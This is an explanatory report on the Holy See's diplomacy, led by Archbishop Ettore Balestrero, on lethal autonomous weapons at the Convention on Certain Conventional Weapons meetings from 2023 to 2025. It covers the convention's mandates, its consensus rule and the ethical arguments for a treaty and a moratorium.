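# Archbishop Ettore Balestrero and the Holy See on autonomous weapons at the annual CCW meetings

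## What do the annual meetings decide, and who speaks there for the Holy See?

Archbishop Ettore Balestrero has represented the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, at the United Nations in Geneva since 2023. His work there includes the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. Its parties meet in Geneva every November, and since 2013 they have dealt with lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The Holy See wants a binding treaty on these weapons and a moratorium on their development and use while states negotiate it. Its chances of getting either depend heavily on how the November meetings work.

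### The convention and its protocols

The treaty's full name limits its subject to conventional weapons that may be thought "excessively injurious" or "indiscriminate" in their effects. States adopted the convention on 10 October 1980, and it entered into force in 1983. According to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the treaty covers weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering or affect civilians indiscriminately.

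The convention itself contains general provisions on how to join and how to add new rules, while the bans and restrictions are in five attached protocols. Protocol I covers weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, Protocol II mines and booby traps, Protocol III incendiary weapons, Protocol IV blinding lasers, and Protocol V unexploded and abandoned munitions left after a war. Parties choose which protocols to accept. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, last updated in March 2025, lists 128 parties, of which 121 had accepted Protocol I but only 99 had accepted Protocol V. A sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, would likewise bind only the parties that chose to join it.

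Article 8 of the convention allows any party to propose, at any time, a protocol on a kind of weapon that the existing protocols don't cover. The closest precedent for what the Holy See has in mind is Protocol IV on blinding lasers, which the parties adopted in 1995, before anyone had used these weapons in war.

### From the annual meeting to the expert group and back

States that have joined the convention are called "High Contracting Parties", and their yearly gathering is the Meeting of High Contracting Parties. The United Nations gives it three tasks: to review how the convention and its protocols are working, to consider the work of the government experts, and to decide the experts' mandate, which sets out what they may do next. A longer Review Conference replaces the annual meeting about every five years. The sixth met in December 2021, and the parties set the seventh for 16 to 20 November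 2026.

The annual meeting is short, and most of the discussion of autonomous weapons takes place in the expert group. The UN General Assembly's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2024) lists ten days for the expert group in 2024, five in March and five in August. It lists three for the annual meeting, from 13 to 15 November, immediately after one-day meetings of the parties to Protocol V and to the amended Protocol II. So the parties set a mandate in November, the experts work under it the following spring and summer and report back, and the parties then decide whether to renew or change it.

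Before there was a standing group, the parties held informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons. The first of these, in May 2014, was also the first multilateral meeting anywhere on the subject, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2014). In 2016 the Fifth Review Conference set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, which has worked since 2017. The group adopted eleven guiding principles in 2018 and 2019. They reaffirm that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons, but they are not a treaty.

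An expert group's work can lead to a treaty. An earlier group, which the parties created in 2001, worked on explosive remnants of war, and the annual meeting of November 2003 adopted Protocol V. But a group cannot go beyond its mandate, so diplomats spend much of each November negotiating a few verbs in the mandate's text.

The expert group's mandate determines what it can do with a proposal, such as a draft article forbidding weapons that no human can switch off. Under a mandate to "discuss", delegations can comment on the draft, but any that dislike it can object that drafting is outside the mandate. Under a mandate to "formulate elements", the group may work on the wording, though nobody has agreed that it will end up in a treaty. Only under a mandate to "negotiate" do delegations bargain over the text of a protocol for states to join.

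The actual mandates have moved slowly along this scale. In 2014 the experts were to "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Holy See's representative in Geneva, told them the mandate was "simply to discuss in an informal setting", as Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014) records. A later text, which the United Nations published after the Sixth Review Conference, had the group "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Since November 2023 its task has been to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", wording repeated in the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). "Without prejudging its nature" means that the instrument could still be a political declaration, which is not legally binding. Campaigners had wanted much faster progress. In April 2018 Human Rights Watch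 (2018) urged the parties to agree that November on a mandate to negotiate a Protocol VI banning fully autonomous weapons, and to finish by the end of 2019.

### Consensus

The CCW parties decide by consensus, which means a decision passes if no party objects. In the United Nations record of the 2009 annual meeting, for example, the chair says that if there is no objection, he will take it that the meeting wishes to confirm a nomination, and the next line reads "It was so decided." The parties can also decide this way in writing. In 2025 they chose their chair by a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless a party objects.

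Consensus is therefore a little easier to reach than a unanimous vote, since a government with doubts can keep quiet and let a decision through, but it is far harder to reach than a majority. The parties to the separate treaty on cluster munitions decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, according to the rules of procedure that UNODA publishes. If all 85 parties that attended the CCW's annual meeting in November 2025 had voted under that rule, 57 could have carried a decision, whereas under the CCW's own rule any one of them could have blocked it.

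The expert group adopts its report by consensus and the parties then adopt the next mandate the same way, so a state that fails to water down a text in the summer can try again in November. Ray Acheson of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will saw this happen at the 2022 meeting, the last before Balestrero's appointment. In *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW*, Acheson (2022) blamed a single delegation, Russia, for overriding nearly everyone else, and called the CCW a forum "where consensus is wielded as veto". Acheson writes as a campaigner, but the consensus rule does let any one party block a decision.

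### A full party with an observer's title

The Holy See is a full party to the CCW. The title of its envoy in Geneva, Permanent Observer, is misleading at these meetings because it comes from the Holy See's status at the United Nations, where it has been a permanent observer since 1964 and can attend the General Assembly but not vote. Membership of the convention is separate from UN membership. The attendance list for November 2025 places the Holy See among the High Contracting Parties, while Thailand, a UN member for decades, appears among the observers because it has never joined the convention. The Holy See can take the floor, submit working papers and propose protocols like any state. Decisions pass only if no party objects, so it could in principle block one.

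The Holy See acceded to the convention and its first four protocols on 22 July 1997, when its instrument of accession reached the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty. That deposit is the legal act of accession. In a declaration it made on joining Protocol V, the Holy See (2005) gave the date as 16 June 1997, which is probably the day it drew up the instrument.

In the same declaration, the Holy See, which has no army in the field, said it was joining the treaty because it wished "to renew its encouragement to the International Community" to keep reducing the suffering that war causes. It has used its seat to ask for more than the other parties were offering. When Tomasi addressed them in November 2005, he welcomed Protocol V but said the Holy See would have liked a stronger one. He also appealed, "again", for a moratorium on sub-munitions, the small bomblets that cluster weapons scatter,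 and for a specific mandate to study them. The Holy See would later ask for much the same on autonomous weapons, an immediate halt and a mandate to work on rules.

### Balestrero's office

Pope Francis appointed Balestrero, then papal ambassador to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, as Permanent Observer on 21 June 2023. The CCW is a small part of the post, which according to the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2023) covers the UN Office and the specialised institutions in Geneva, the World Trade Organization and the International Organization for Migration. Balestrero formally took up his duties at the UN that September, when he handed his letter of nomination to the head of the Geneva office, according to UN Geneva's *New Permanent Observer of the Holy See Presents Letter of Nomination* (2023). His first annual meeting of the CCW parties was two months later.

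He still held the post in late November 2026, after the dates of the Seventh Review Conference. Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat speaks of importance of ‘preventive peace’* quotes him as Permanent Observer on 24 November, and its *Holy See ‘deeply concerned’ by violations of right to religious freedom* does so on 26 November.

Other members of the mission sometimes speak in the envoy's place, so holding the office doesn't prove that the envoy gave a particular speech. Balestrero also speaks about autonomous weapons outside the annual meeting. On 26 August 2024, he called for a moratorium in a speech to the expert group, which the National Catholic Register covered in *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots* (2024).

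### The position Balestrero inherited

The Holy See spoke at the annual meeting of November 2013, when the CCW took up autonomous weapons. In *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones*, Tomasi (2013) backed the chair's plan for a first mandate "to start thinking about these important and urgent matters". He gave autonomous weapons one paragraph, objecting that machines cannot make moral judgements over life and death, and spent the rest of the speech on armed drones, which were already in heavy use. He wanted more openness about drone strikes, clearer accountability, and operators with the training and time to make sound ethical decisions.

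A year later, Tomasi (2014), in *Statement of the Holy See at the Meeting of the States Parties*, asked the parties to renew the mandate on autonomous weapons, keep an official record of the statements and debates, and put the use of explosive weapons in populated areas on the CCW's agenda. He also pressed them to discuss armed drones, arguing that having a mandate on autonomous weapons did not excuse them from doing so. He was cautious about autonomous weapons. He hoped that reflection would lead "eventually" to a decision on the necessary measures, but he did not say what they should be and mentioned neither a ban nor a moratorium.

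Tomasi got the renewed mandate but not the record he had requested. Reaching Critical Will reported that the chair, Ambassador Remigiusz Henczel of Poland, proposed five days of informal discussions "with documentation", and that nobody objected at the time. The mandate that the parties then adopted was for "up to five days" and did not mention documentation. Tomasi had no more success on explosive weapons within the CCW. At the 2015 annual meeting, the Holy See proposed an expert group on their use in populated areas, according to the International Network on Explosive Weapons (INEW). By 2021, the Holy See was taking part in talks on a political declaration about these weapons, which states were drafting outside the convention.

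Tomasi's successor, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, went further at the annual meeting on 22 November 2018, urging the parties to make "a courageous and enlightened decision of prohibiting LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapons systems), as Glatz reported in *Vatican official*. A Catholic News Agency report (2018) from the following week confirms the year. Human Rights Watch had hoped this meeting would produce a negotiating mandate. Jurkovič argued that the time to act was before the weapons became a reality of war, and he appealed to earlier decisions against other kinds of weapon. The examples in Glatz's report are the landmine ban and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which are odd choices for this audience because states concluded both outside the CCW. The ban on blinding lasers would have been a better example because it is a CCW protocol.

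Three years later there were still no negotiations. The expert group ended its last session before the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, without agreeing on a way forward. Zengarini, in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*, attributed the slow progress to resistance from countries including the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia. The Holy See submitted a working paper to the conference, CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3, titled "Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems". The phrase "normative and operational framework" is CCW vocabulary that also appears in the expert group's mandates, and it is broad enough for both states that want a treaty and states that do not.

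In the plainer speech that went with it, delivered on 15 December, Monsignor John Putzer told the conference that the Holy See was disappointed. He spoke as chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who runs a mission when its head is absent. He repeated the Holy See's call for negotiations on a legally binding instrument, with a moratorium on developing and using the weapons in the meantime. He also said the Holy See expected human supervision of any weapon system to be "adequate, meaningful, and consistent". By "adequate" he meant enough to uphold ethical principles and humanitarian law. "Meaningful" supervision kept the human person as the point of reference even where no specific rule applied, and "consistent" supervision ruled out a system that could ever contradict the purpose its human commanders had set.

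Finally, Putzer proposed an international organisation for artificial intelligence through which all states could share scientific and technical information for peaceful uses. Of his proposals, only the negotiations were clearly within the conference's power to grant. Any government can declare a moratorium without consensus in Geneva, and an organisation to spread the peaceful benefits of AI is far from the purpose of a treaty on excessively injurious weapons.

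## What did the Holy See ask for in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and what did the meetings decide?

The Holy See's only recorded request on autonomous weapons at these three annual meetings came in 2023, when it backed the negotiation of a legally binding instrument. It spoke again in 2024, but no text of that speech has been found, and in 2025 the parties dropped the debate. The parties changed the expert group's mandate once in these years, in November 2023, but the new mandate did not extend to negotiations.

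### 2023: support for a treaty, and a new mandate

The parties spent the first day of the 15 to 17 November 2023 meeting on the rules of procedure, which they have to confirm before they can start. Russia objected to the rules on observers, who include UN agencies, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaign groups. It wanted observers to speak only in "informal mode", outside the formal sessions. *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) names 22 delegations that defended the existing practice. The chair, Ambassador Federico Villegas of Argentina, made several proposals, but Russia accepted none. The parties need consensus to confirm their rules, so they moved the whole debate into informal mode.

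This allowed the meeting to continue but left few written records. The final report from the United Nations lists only two plenary meetings and doesn't summarise any speeches. The Holy See submitted no working paper, so the source for its position is the notes that Varella and Acheson took for Reaching Critical Will. They list it among the delegations that "expressed support for the negotiation of a legally binding instrument", along with the African Group, the Non-Aligned Movement, Mexico, Pakistan, the Philippines, South Africa and others. The notes don't quote the Holy See or say anything else about its views on autonomous weapons. It probably spoke on 16 or 17 November, when delegations rushed through the topics they had not reached on the first day.

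It is also unclear who delivered the 2023 statement. The United Nations' *List of participants* (2023) names Balestrero as head of delegation, Monsignor John Putzer as his deputy and Stefano Saldi as an attaché. Putzer had delivered the Holy See's speech at the 2021 Review Conference, so he could plausibly have delivered this one too. The statement gives the Holy See's position whoever spoke, but there is too little evidence to quote it as Balestrero's words.

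The Holy See in effect asked for a stronger mandate, because it wanted negotiations and the mandate in force, which the parties had agreed in 2022, covered only proposals and "possible measures". Negotiations required the parties to agree on a new one. It is unknown whether the Holy See proposed any wording, and unclear where it wanted the negotiations to take place. Varella and Acheson report that a group of states called the G15 wanted a new CCW protocol, and they separately list delegations that favoured handling the issue within the CCW. The Holy See is in neither group, but they warn that their account is not comprehensive, so its absence is weak evidence of where it wanted the negotiations held.

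There is less evidence that the Holy See complained about slow progress in November 2023. Zengarini reported that it had complained in December 2021, but nobody reported that it did so again, or that it called for a moratorium. It may have done both. Varella and Acheson sorted the speeches by subject and usually gave each delegation a few words, so they could easily have left out a sentence about delay.

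On the last day the parties turned to the draft report, and observers had to leave the room. Delegations negotiated the expert group's new mandate in private, partly after hours. Pax Christi International, a Catholic peace movement, and the World Council of Churches were at the meeting but could not follow these talks. As a party, the Holy See could follow them, but anything it said there is not public.

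The new mandate let the experts draft "elements of an instrument" of any legal kind, along with other possible measures. The rest of it fixed how they would work:

- The group meets for ten days every year.
- It takes into account the existing CCW protocols and the parties' own proposals, and brings in legal, military and technological expertise.
- It adopts its report by consensus and submits it to the Seventh Review Conference.
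- It should finish as soon as possible, "preferably before the end of 2025".

The Holy See had backed negotiations on a binding treaty, but the parties only allowed the experts to draft parts of a text that might become one. The list of expertise left out ethics, as it had in 2022, although the Holy See had centered its 2021 working paper on ethical concerns.

Varella and Acheson thought the wording was "designed to give an illusion of moving closer to negotiations", which now looks too harsh a judgement on the mandate. The 2022 text had referred only to "measures", while the new phrase, "elements of an instrument", gave the group's chair grounds to propose a draft and keep revising it. Two years later, a third of the parties considered that draft good enough to negotiate from. But Varella and Acheson were right that the mandate did not oblige the parties to start negotiations, and by the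 end of 2025 they had not done so.

The new mandate's reporting date mattered as much as its verbs. Under the 2022 mandate, the group had reported to the next annual meeting, which then had to decide what came next. Under the new one, it would report to the Review Conference, which the parties later set for November 2026, and until then its chair would only "update" the annual meetings. A party could still propose a stronger mandate in 2024 or 2025, but the schedule did not require the others to consider one. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had just called for a treaty by 2026, and the CCW had almost no chance of meeting that deadline because the group's report was not due until November of that year.

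### 2024: a speech without a text

Russia raised the issue of observers again when the parties met on 13 November 2024, this time with detailed conditions. According to Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, Russia would confirm the rules only if non-governmental organizations spoke once each, informally, after states had finished every substantive agenda item, and "only in a nonpoliticized manner". Austria replied that a delegation could already raise a point of order if an observer became too political. Germany doubted that an annual meeting had the power to reinterpret the rules so drastically. Hours of closed consultations failed, and the meeting continued informally for the second year running.

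The Holy See does not appear among the speakers in the open part of that dispute. It spoke the next day, 14 November. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024) places it late in the general debate, between Saudi Arabia and Costa Rica. The Holy See was not among the 25 speakers in a separate debate on autonomous weapons earlier that day.

The Holy See may still have addressed autonomous weapons in the general debate. Kazakhstan also skipped the separate debate and spoke only in the general one, yet Varella reports that it supported a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. Varella's summary of what delegations said on autonomous weapons does not mention the Holy See, but it leaves out many other speakers too.

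The speaker is just as uncertain, because the list gives "Holy See (Mr.)", which would fit Balestrero or any of the men on his staff. The full speech may survive in the UN's recordings. The log of one session from the day before, the United Nations' *Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW* (2024), comes with an automatic transcript and a warning that the UN cannot guarantee its accuracy. Until somebody publishes a reliable text, there is no basis for saying that the Holy See asked for a stronger mandate in November 2024 or criticised the pace of the talks. Balestrero did call for a moratorium that August, but at a meeting of the expert group, which had a different agenda.

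Other delegations did complain about the pace. Brazil conceded that the expert group had the advantage of including all the major players, but said this should not become an excuse for "indefinite delays". Mexico wanted more discussion of meaningful human control, while China, India and the United Kingdom preferred to concentrate on definitions. Russia held that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and does not need adapting. Russia's position is a serious obstacle to the Holy See's request, because the parties cannot agree to negotiate new rules while one of them is prepared to object.

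On the final day the parties argued over the wording of their report until evening. The United Nations' index of the recordings, *Annual Meeting of the States Parties to the Convention on Prohibitions*, lists sessions starting at 10:30, 15:13 and 18:05. Russia spoke about thirty times. The Holy See is not on that day's list of speakers, so if it did ask for something on 14 November, it did not press the point in the open discussion of the text.

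The 2024 meeting changed nothing on autonomous weapons. It recalled the 2023 mandate, according to the United Nations report of 2025. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wrote in *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024) that the meeting ended "without notable progress". The expert group continued under its existing terms, with another ten days of meetings in 2025.

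### 2025: thirty-one minutes

By September 2025 the parties had not found a chair for their next meeting. The convention's regional groups take turns to nominate one, and three of them told the secretariat that they had no candidate. The Non-Aligned Movement had also given up its turn in 2023, which is how the job had come to Villegas. On 17 October 2025 the movement nominated Ambassador Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero of Uganda, on the understanding that the meeting would be cut from three days to one and take only the administrative decisions needed to continue the convention's work in 2026. There would be no general debate, though parties could still submit working papers. The other parties accepted these terms in writing, and the final report states that the arrangement "does not set a precedent".

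Varella (2025) writes in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* that the 12 November meeting lasted 31 minutes. She adds that it seemed to have been difficult to find a delegation willing to chair the Review Conference, which did not surprise her because some states had used procedure to prevent debate at earlier meetings.

Balestrero again headed the Holy See's delegation in 2025. The United Nations' *List of participants* (2025) names Saldi and Monsignor Riyyan Mendoza, the mission's first secretary, as the other members. None of the three gave a speech. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2025 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2025) includes statements only from the chair and the United States.

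The parties did schedule the 2026 meetings. The expert group would meet from 2 to 6 March and from 31 August to 4 September, a preparatory committee would follow from 7 to 9 September, and the Review Conference would open on 16 November. The group would therefore miss the target of finishing "preferably before the end of 2025" and use nearly all the time its mandate allowed. The parties also recommended an agenda for the Review Conference that includes "proposals for additional protocols", the item under which a party could propose a treaty on autonomous weapons.

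The Holy See could still have made its case in writing, as it had in 2021. UNODA (2025) lists nineteen working papers for the meeting, none from the Holy See. The most important for its cause is CCW/MSP/2025/WP.5, which Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland submitted on behalf of 42 parties. It began as a joint statement that Brazil read to the expert group in September 2025. Two observer states, Kiribati and Thailand, also associated themselves with it.

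The paper is about the "rolling text", the draft that the expert group's chair revises as the talks go on. The signatories describe this text as unfinished but coherent. It follows the two-tier approach, which prohibits some lethal autonomous weapons outright and restricts the design and use of others. The signatories also see growing agreement on a principle of "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They offer to keep improving the draft until the mandate runs out, and they expect negotiators to resolve any remaining issues after that. In the United Nations' *Working paper* (2025), they conclude that they are "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW" and invite all other parties to support this.

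That is close to what the Holy See had backed two years earlier. The signatories include France, Germany and Italy, none of which Varella and Acheson had listed in 2023 as supporting a binding instrument. The Holy See did not sign. There is no public explanation, but its absence does not mean that it opposed the paper. Besides groups, Varella and Acheson had listed thirteen individual parties that supported negotiating a binding instrument in 2023. Only six of them signed the paper: Guatemala, Mexico, Pakistan, Panama, Sierra Leone and Spain. The other seven were the Holy See, Cuba, Iraq, the Philippines, South Africa, Sri Lanka and Venezuela.

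The paper also asks for less than the Holy See has wanted in the past. It refers throughout to "an instrument" without saying that it should be legally binding, and it does not mention a moratorium. A delegation that insisted on both might have hesitated to sign, but so might one that rarely joins other countries' statements or was slow to reply.

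## What reasons does Balestrero give, and how does he tie them to wider disarmament?

Balestrero gave his fullest reasons in two speeches to the expert group in 2024, on 4 March and 26 August. Neither occasion was an annual meeting, but the speeches are the best guide to why the Holy See wants a treaty. The August text is public in full. The longest account of the March speech is a Vatican News report in Spanish, which Periódico Avenida (2024) carried. Taken together, the speeches contain an argument in four steps, though he never set them out in this order:

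1. A machine can choose between options, but it cannot decide in the moral sense.
2. So it cannot be responsible for killing somebody.
3. So a human being must keep control of lethal force.
4. So states need a binding treaty to secure that control, and a moratorium until they have one.

### Choosing, deciding and being responsible

Pope Francis distinguished choosing from deciding when he spoke to the G7 leaders about AI in June 2024. Balestrero (2024) repeated the distinction to the expert group in his August speech, *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*. Machines produce "technical algorithmic choices", while human beings "in their hearts are capable of deciding". For Francis, an ethical decision takes account of an action's outcomes, the values at stake, and the duties that follow from those values.

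Targeting software makes a choice when, for example, it compares a truck with thousands of stored images, rates it a probable missile launcher and ranks it above the car behind it. Whether to destroy the truck is a decision for someone who knows that there is a village beside the road and that attackers owe its people some care. In March Balestrero had been stricter about the vocabulary, saying it was wrong to speak of machines "deciding" or "judging" at all, since they only carry out instructions and simulate human behaviour.

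Taken literally, this would make a treaty unnecessary, because machines could not do what it prohibited. The objection makes more sense if it is aimed at people who let a machine's choice replace a decision they should have made themselves.

Balestrero also claimed that no set of algorithms, "no matter how complex", could replicate human moral judgement. His claim covers every future machine, and he based it on the nature of the human person rather than on engineering evidence. A government that regards the mind as a physical process has no particular reason to agree. But it can still accept that a machine is not responsible for what it does, because nobody can put a weapon on trial or demand that it justify itself. In *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons*, Merlo quotes Balestrero's March description of machines as "objects and not subjects", which cannot be held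 accountable. The CCW parties had already agreed, in one of the expert group's eleven guiding principles, that accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

### Why a human must keep control

The step from responsibility to control is harder to justify. An artillery shell is not a responsible agent either, and the soldiers who fire it answer for the result. It is not clear why a commander who launches an autonomous drone couldn't answer for it in the same way.

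One reply is that the commander may be unable to foresee what the drone will attack. Word on Fire's *No Machine Should Choose* (2024), a Catholic commentary on the August speech, asks whether the developer, the commander or the state would answer for a drone that mistakenly targeted civilians, and warns that perhaps nobody would. A secular state can accept this reply as it stands, but it gives no reason to forbid a system predictable enough for a commander to take responsibility for it.

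Balestrero wanted more than that, and gave human dignity as a further reason. Quoting Francis, he told the group in August that people must keep proper control over the choices of AI programs because "human dignity itself depends on it". On this view, a killing wrongs the victim if none of the killers considered whether that person should die, even if the weapon hit exactly its intended target. Two weeks later, in a *Statement of H.E. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero* (2024) to the parties to the cluster munitions treaty, he gave the Holy See's theological basis for dignity, quoting a Vatican declaration that each person is "willed, created, and loved by God".

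Others reach much the same conclusion without the theology. Addressing the expert group at the same March session, the Red Cross asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons", according to ICRC's *Future generations must be protected* (2024). In August 2026 the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line", according to Silverman's *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (2026). A state can accept the premise about dignity without sharing the Holy See's religion, but it has to think that how people die in war matters as well as how many.

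The Holy See is less clear about what it means by control. In April 2015 Tomasi told an expert meeting that it would be wise to prohibit lethal robots that humans cannot effectively control (Vatican Radio, 2015). In March 2024 Balestrero asked for "adequate, meaningful and consistent" supervision, the phrase Putzer had explained in 2021. In August he welcomed the terms "appropriate control" and "human judgement" in the chair's draft and asked for more clarity about them, but proposed no definition.

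The definition would matter a great deal in practice. An officer might approve each target, or might only set the area and hours in which a weapon may attack and let it find targets itself. The second arrangement could satisfy someone concerned mainly with accountability, but the argument from dignity seems to require the first, at least when the targets are people.

### The case for a moratorium

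In August Balestrero called a binding instrument a matter of "the utmost urgency", given the pace of technology and of research on military AI. He asked for an immediate moratorium on development and use "in the meantime". The accounts of the March speech do not mention a moratorium, but they report that he asked the group to work on prohibitions and regulations based on a system's degree of autonomy.

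At the first expert meeting, Tomasi recommended, as a general principle, precaution and time to reflect when humanity faces large and decisive challenges (Vatican Radio, *Archb. Tomasi*, 2014). Balestrero added that it was "profoundly distressing" that battlefields in current wars were becoming "testing grounds" for more and more sophisticated weapons. His complaint supports a halt to use as well as development, because armies learn from each deployment how to improve the next version, and the people in the war zone bear the risk.

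Balestrero named no country. The Catholic Herald (2025) connected his appeal with Gaza, where Israel has used automated sentry guns on the border fence and an AI system called Habsora that identifies bombing targets much faster than people can. Word on Fire also mentions Ukraine's use of autonomous drones against Russian targets. Varella reports that at the November 2024 annual meeting, Palestine said it had warned for years that armies would test AI-powered systems on people in the Global South. Israel replied that humans identified targets and that it used no AI system that chose them autonomously. If that is accurate, the moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons that Balestrero proposed would not cover Habsora, so it may not address everything he complained about.

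Balestrero also did not explain how anyone would verify that a government had stopped writing targeting software, or what a state should do if its enemy continued. The parties had no agreed legal definition of the weapons they were supposed to stop developing. A government that expects to be invaded would want all of this settled before it stopped its own development.

### Does existing law already cover these weapons?

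The Holy See agrees with Russia that humanitarian law applies in full to autonomous weapons, but disagrees that existing law is sufficient. Tomasi said in 2014 that these weapons must pass a legal examination like any other weapon. In August 2024 Balestrero supported the chair's effort to identify systems "wholly or partially incompatible" with humanitarian law, so that states could prohibit or restrict them. But if a weapon cannot be used without breaking the law, its use is already illegal, so Russia can ask what a new treaty would add.

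Tomasi answered in 2014 that autonomous weapons have a "huge deficit" that respect for the rules cannot cure by itself, because compliance would take "human qualities that they inherently lack". This answer mixes two claims. The first, that machines cannot comply with the law, is an argument for enforcing existing law. The disagreement with Russia is about the second, that a weapon might satisfy every existing rule and still be wrong to use.

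Balestrero's reply was more legal. He told the group in August that a conference in Vienna that April, and others like it, showed a growing "conscience publique" that "cannot be ignored". The French phrase alludes to the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 that the CCW's preamble repeats. Where no treaty applies, the clause keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". In October 2023, the Holy See's mission in New York had used the same words in its *Statement at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons*, saying that autonomous weapons violate "the dictates of public conscience".

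This is a clever argument because it relies on the law that Russia calls sufficient. But lawyers disagree about whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself, and a conference of governments and campaigners who are already worried is weak evidence of what the public thinks. Russia could also reply that if public conscience already forbids these weapons, there is even less need for a treaty.

Balestrero came close to a better reply when he asked for a common understanding of control. Existing law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep civilian harm proportionate, but it does not specify how much a human must do in an attack by an autonomous weapon. Each government can decide that for itself when it reviews its own weapons, unless a treaty gives them a common answer. The Red Cross, which has promoted humanitarian law for more than a century, asked the March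 session for "clear and binding restrictions" on the autonomous weapons it did not want banned outright, so Russia can't dismiss the wish for new rules as religious.

### What if machines obeyed the law better than soldiers?

Unlike soldiers, machines don't get tired, panic or take revenge. If trials showed that an autonomous system mistook civilians for combatants half as often as trained infantry did, a ban would lead to the deaths of some civilians, the people the Holy See most wants to protect.

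In March Balestrero warned that systems working without direct human supervision could misidentify targets because of undetected biases picked up through machine learning. The worry is common, and at the annual meeting that November Germany welcomed the expert group's work on such biases. But it applies to badly made systems. Engineers can look for biases and reduce them, and soldiers have biases too.

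The Holy See also argues that applying the law is itself a moral act. In its working paper for the 2026 Review Conference, it says that distinction and proportionality require "unique and irreplaceable human virtues", according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026). The argument is strongest for proportionality. If a mortar crew fires from beside a block of flats, software might recognise the mortar and estimate how many people are at home. But the legal test is whether their expected deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage of silencing the mortar, and somebody has to judge that because the two have no common unit. The argument is much weaker where hardly any such judgement arises, such as when a warship shoots down incoming missiles in open sea.

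Balestrero responded most directly at the end of the March speech, when he said that ever more sophisticated weapons were no lasting solution, even when they were meant to reduce collateral damage, because war begins in the human heart. The Holy See's ultimate aim is to abolish war. Someone who agrees with all of this could still ask which weapon would kill fewer bystanders in the war now going on.

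Neither speech addresses the possibility that an autonomous weapon could kill fewer civilians than one under human control. To be consistent, Balestrero would probably have to say that humans should keep control even if more people die as a result, because dignity should not be weighed against the number of casualties. That is a respectable ethical position, but he has not stated it openly, and this omission is the largest gap in his argument.

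### Landmines, explosive weapons and the wider cause

Balestrero's speeches on autonomous weapons and his speeches on landmines and cluster munitions are linked mostly by shared reasoning. He did not mention autonomous weapons when he spoke about landmines and cluster munitions between 2023 and 2025, nor did he mention mines or cluster munitions to the expert group in August 2024. His colleagues in New York made the connection explicit on 24 October 2025, when the Holy See (2025) objected that anyone, "especially innocent civilians", can set off a landmine by accident, and said that "the same concern applies" to weapons without meaningful human control.

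Balestrero gave his first landmine speech on 24 November 2023, a week after that year's CCW annual meeting. In the *Statement of H.E. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero* (2023), he urged states outside the landmine treaty to join it and "in the meantime" to stop producing and using mines. Nine months later he asked for the same two measures on autonomous weapons. He criticised the use of mines as a "dangerous and artificial" way of seeking security that treats everybody on the other side as an enemy. He also told the parties that meeting their legal deadlines would honour the victims' dignity.

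The Holy See has been just as active on explosive weapons in towns and cities. It was among the first to endorse the Political Declaration on them in Dublin in November 2022. At the ceremony it hoped for a "shift from the paradigm of 'collateral damage' to one of 'intended protection'", according to *Holy See*, an online profile of its record on these weapons. It reportedly supported the declaration again at the CCW's 2023 annual meeting. The declaration is non-binding, and the Holy See considers that kind of instrument too weak for autonomous weapons. Russia's objection is the same in both cases. It told the 2024 annual meeting that humanitarian law already regulates explosive weapons too, and that they fall outside the convention's scope.

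Concern for civilians partly connects all of these causes. Landmines and many cluster munitions are objectionable largely because they cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. If an autonomous weapon could reliably do so, that criticism would not apply, and the Holy See would have to rely on dignity instead, which soldiers also have. Balestrero does think dignity protects soldiers. Catholic Culture's *Holy See ‘deeply concerned’ about continued use of cluster munitions* quotes him as saying at a cluster munitions conference on 16 September 2026 that a soldier's life, like a civilian's, is "of inestimable value".

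### Treaties as moral commitments

Balestrero has repeatedly said that disarmament treaties are moral commitments "to present and future generations" as well as legal obligations. He used the phrase about cluster munitions in September 2024, and again about landmines in a *Statement of H.E. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero* (2025) on 20 June, when several states were planning to leave the landmine treaty. He told the parties that respect for such agreements is not a form of weakness.

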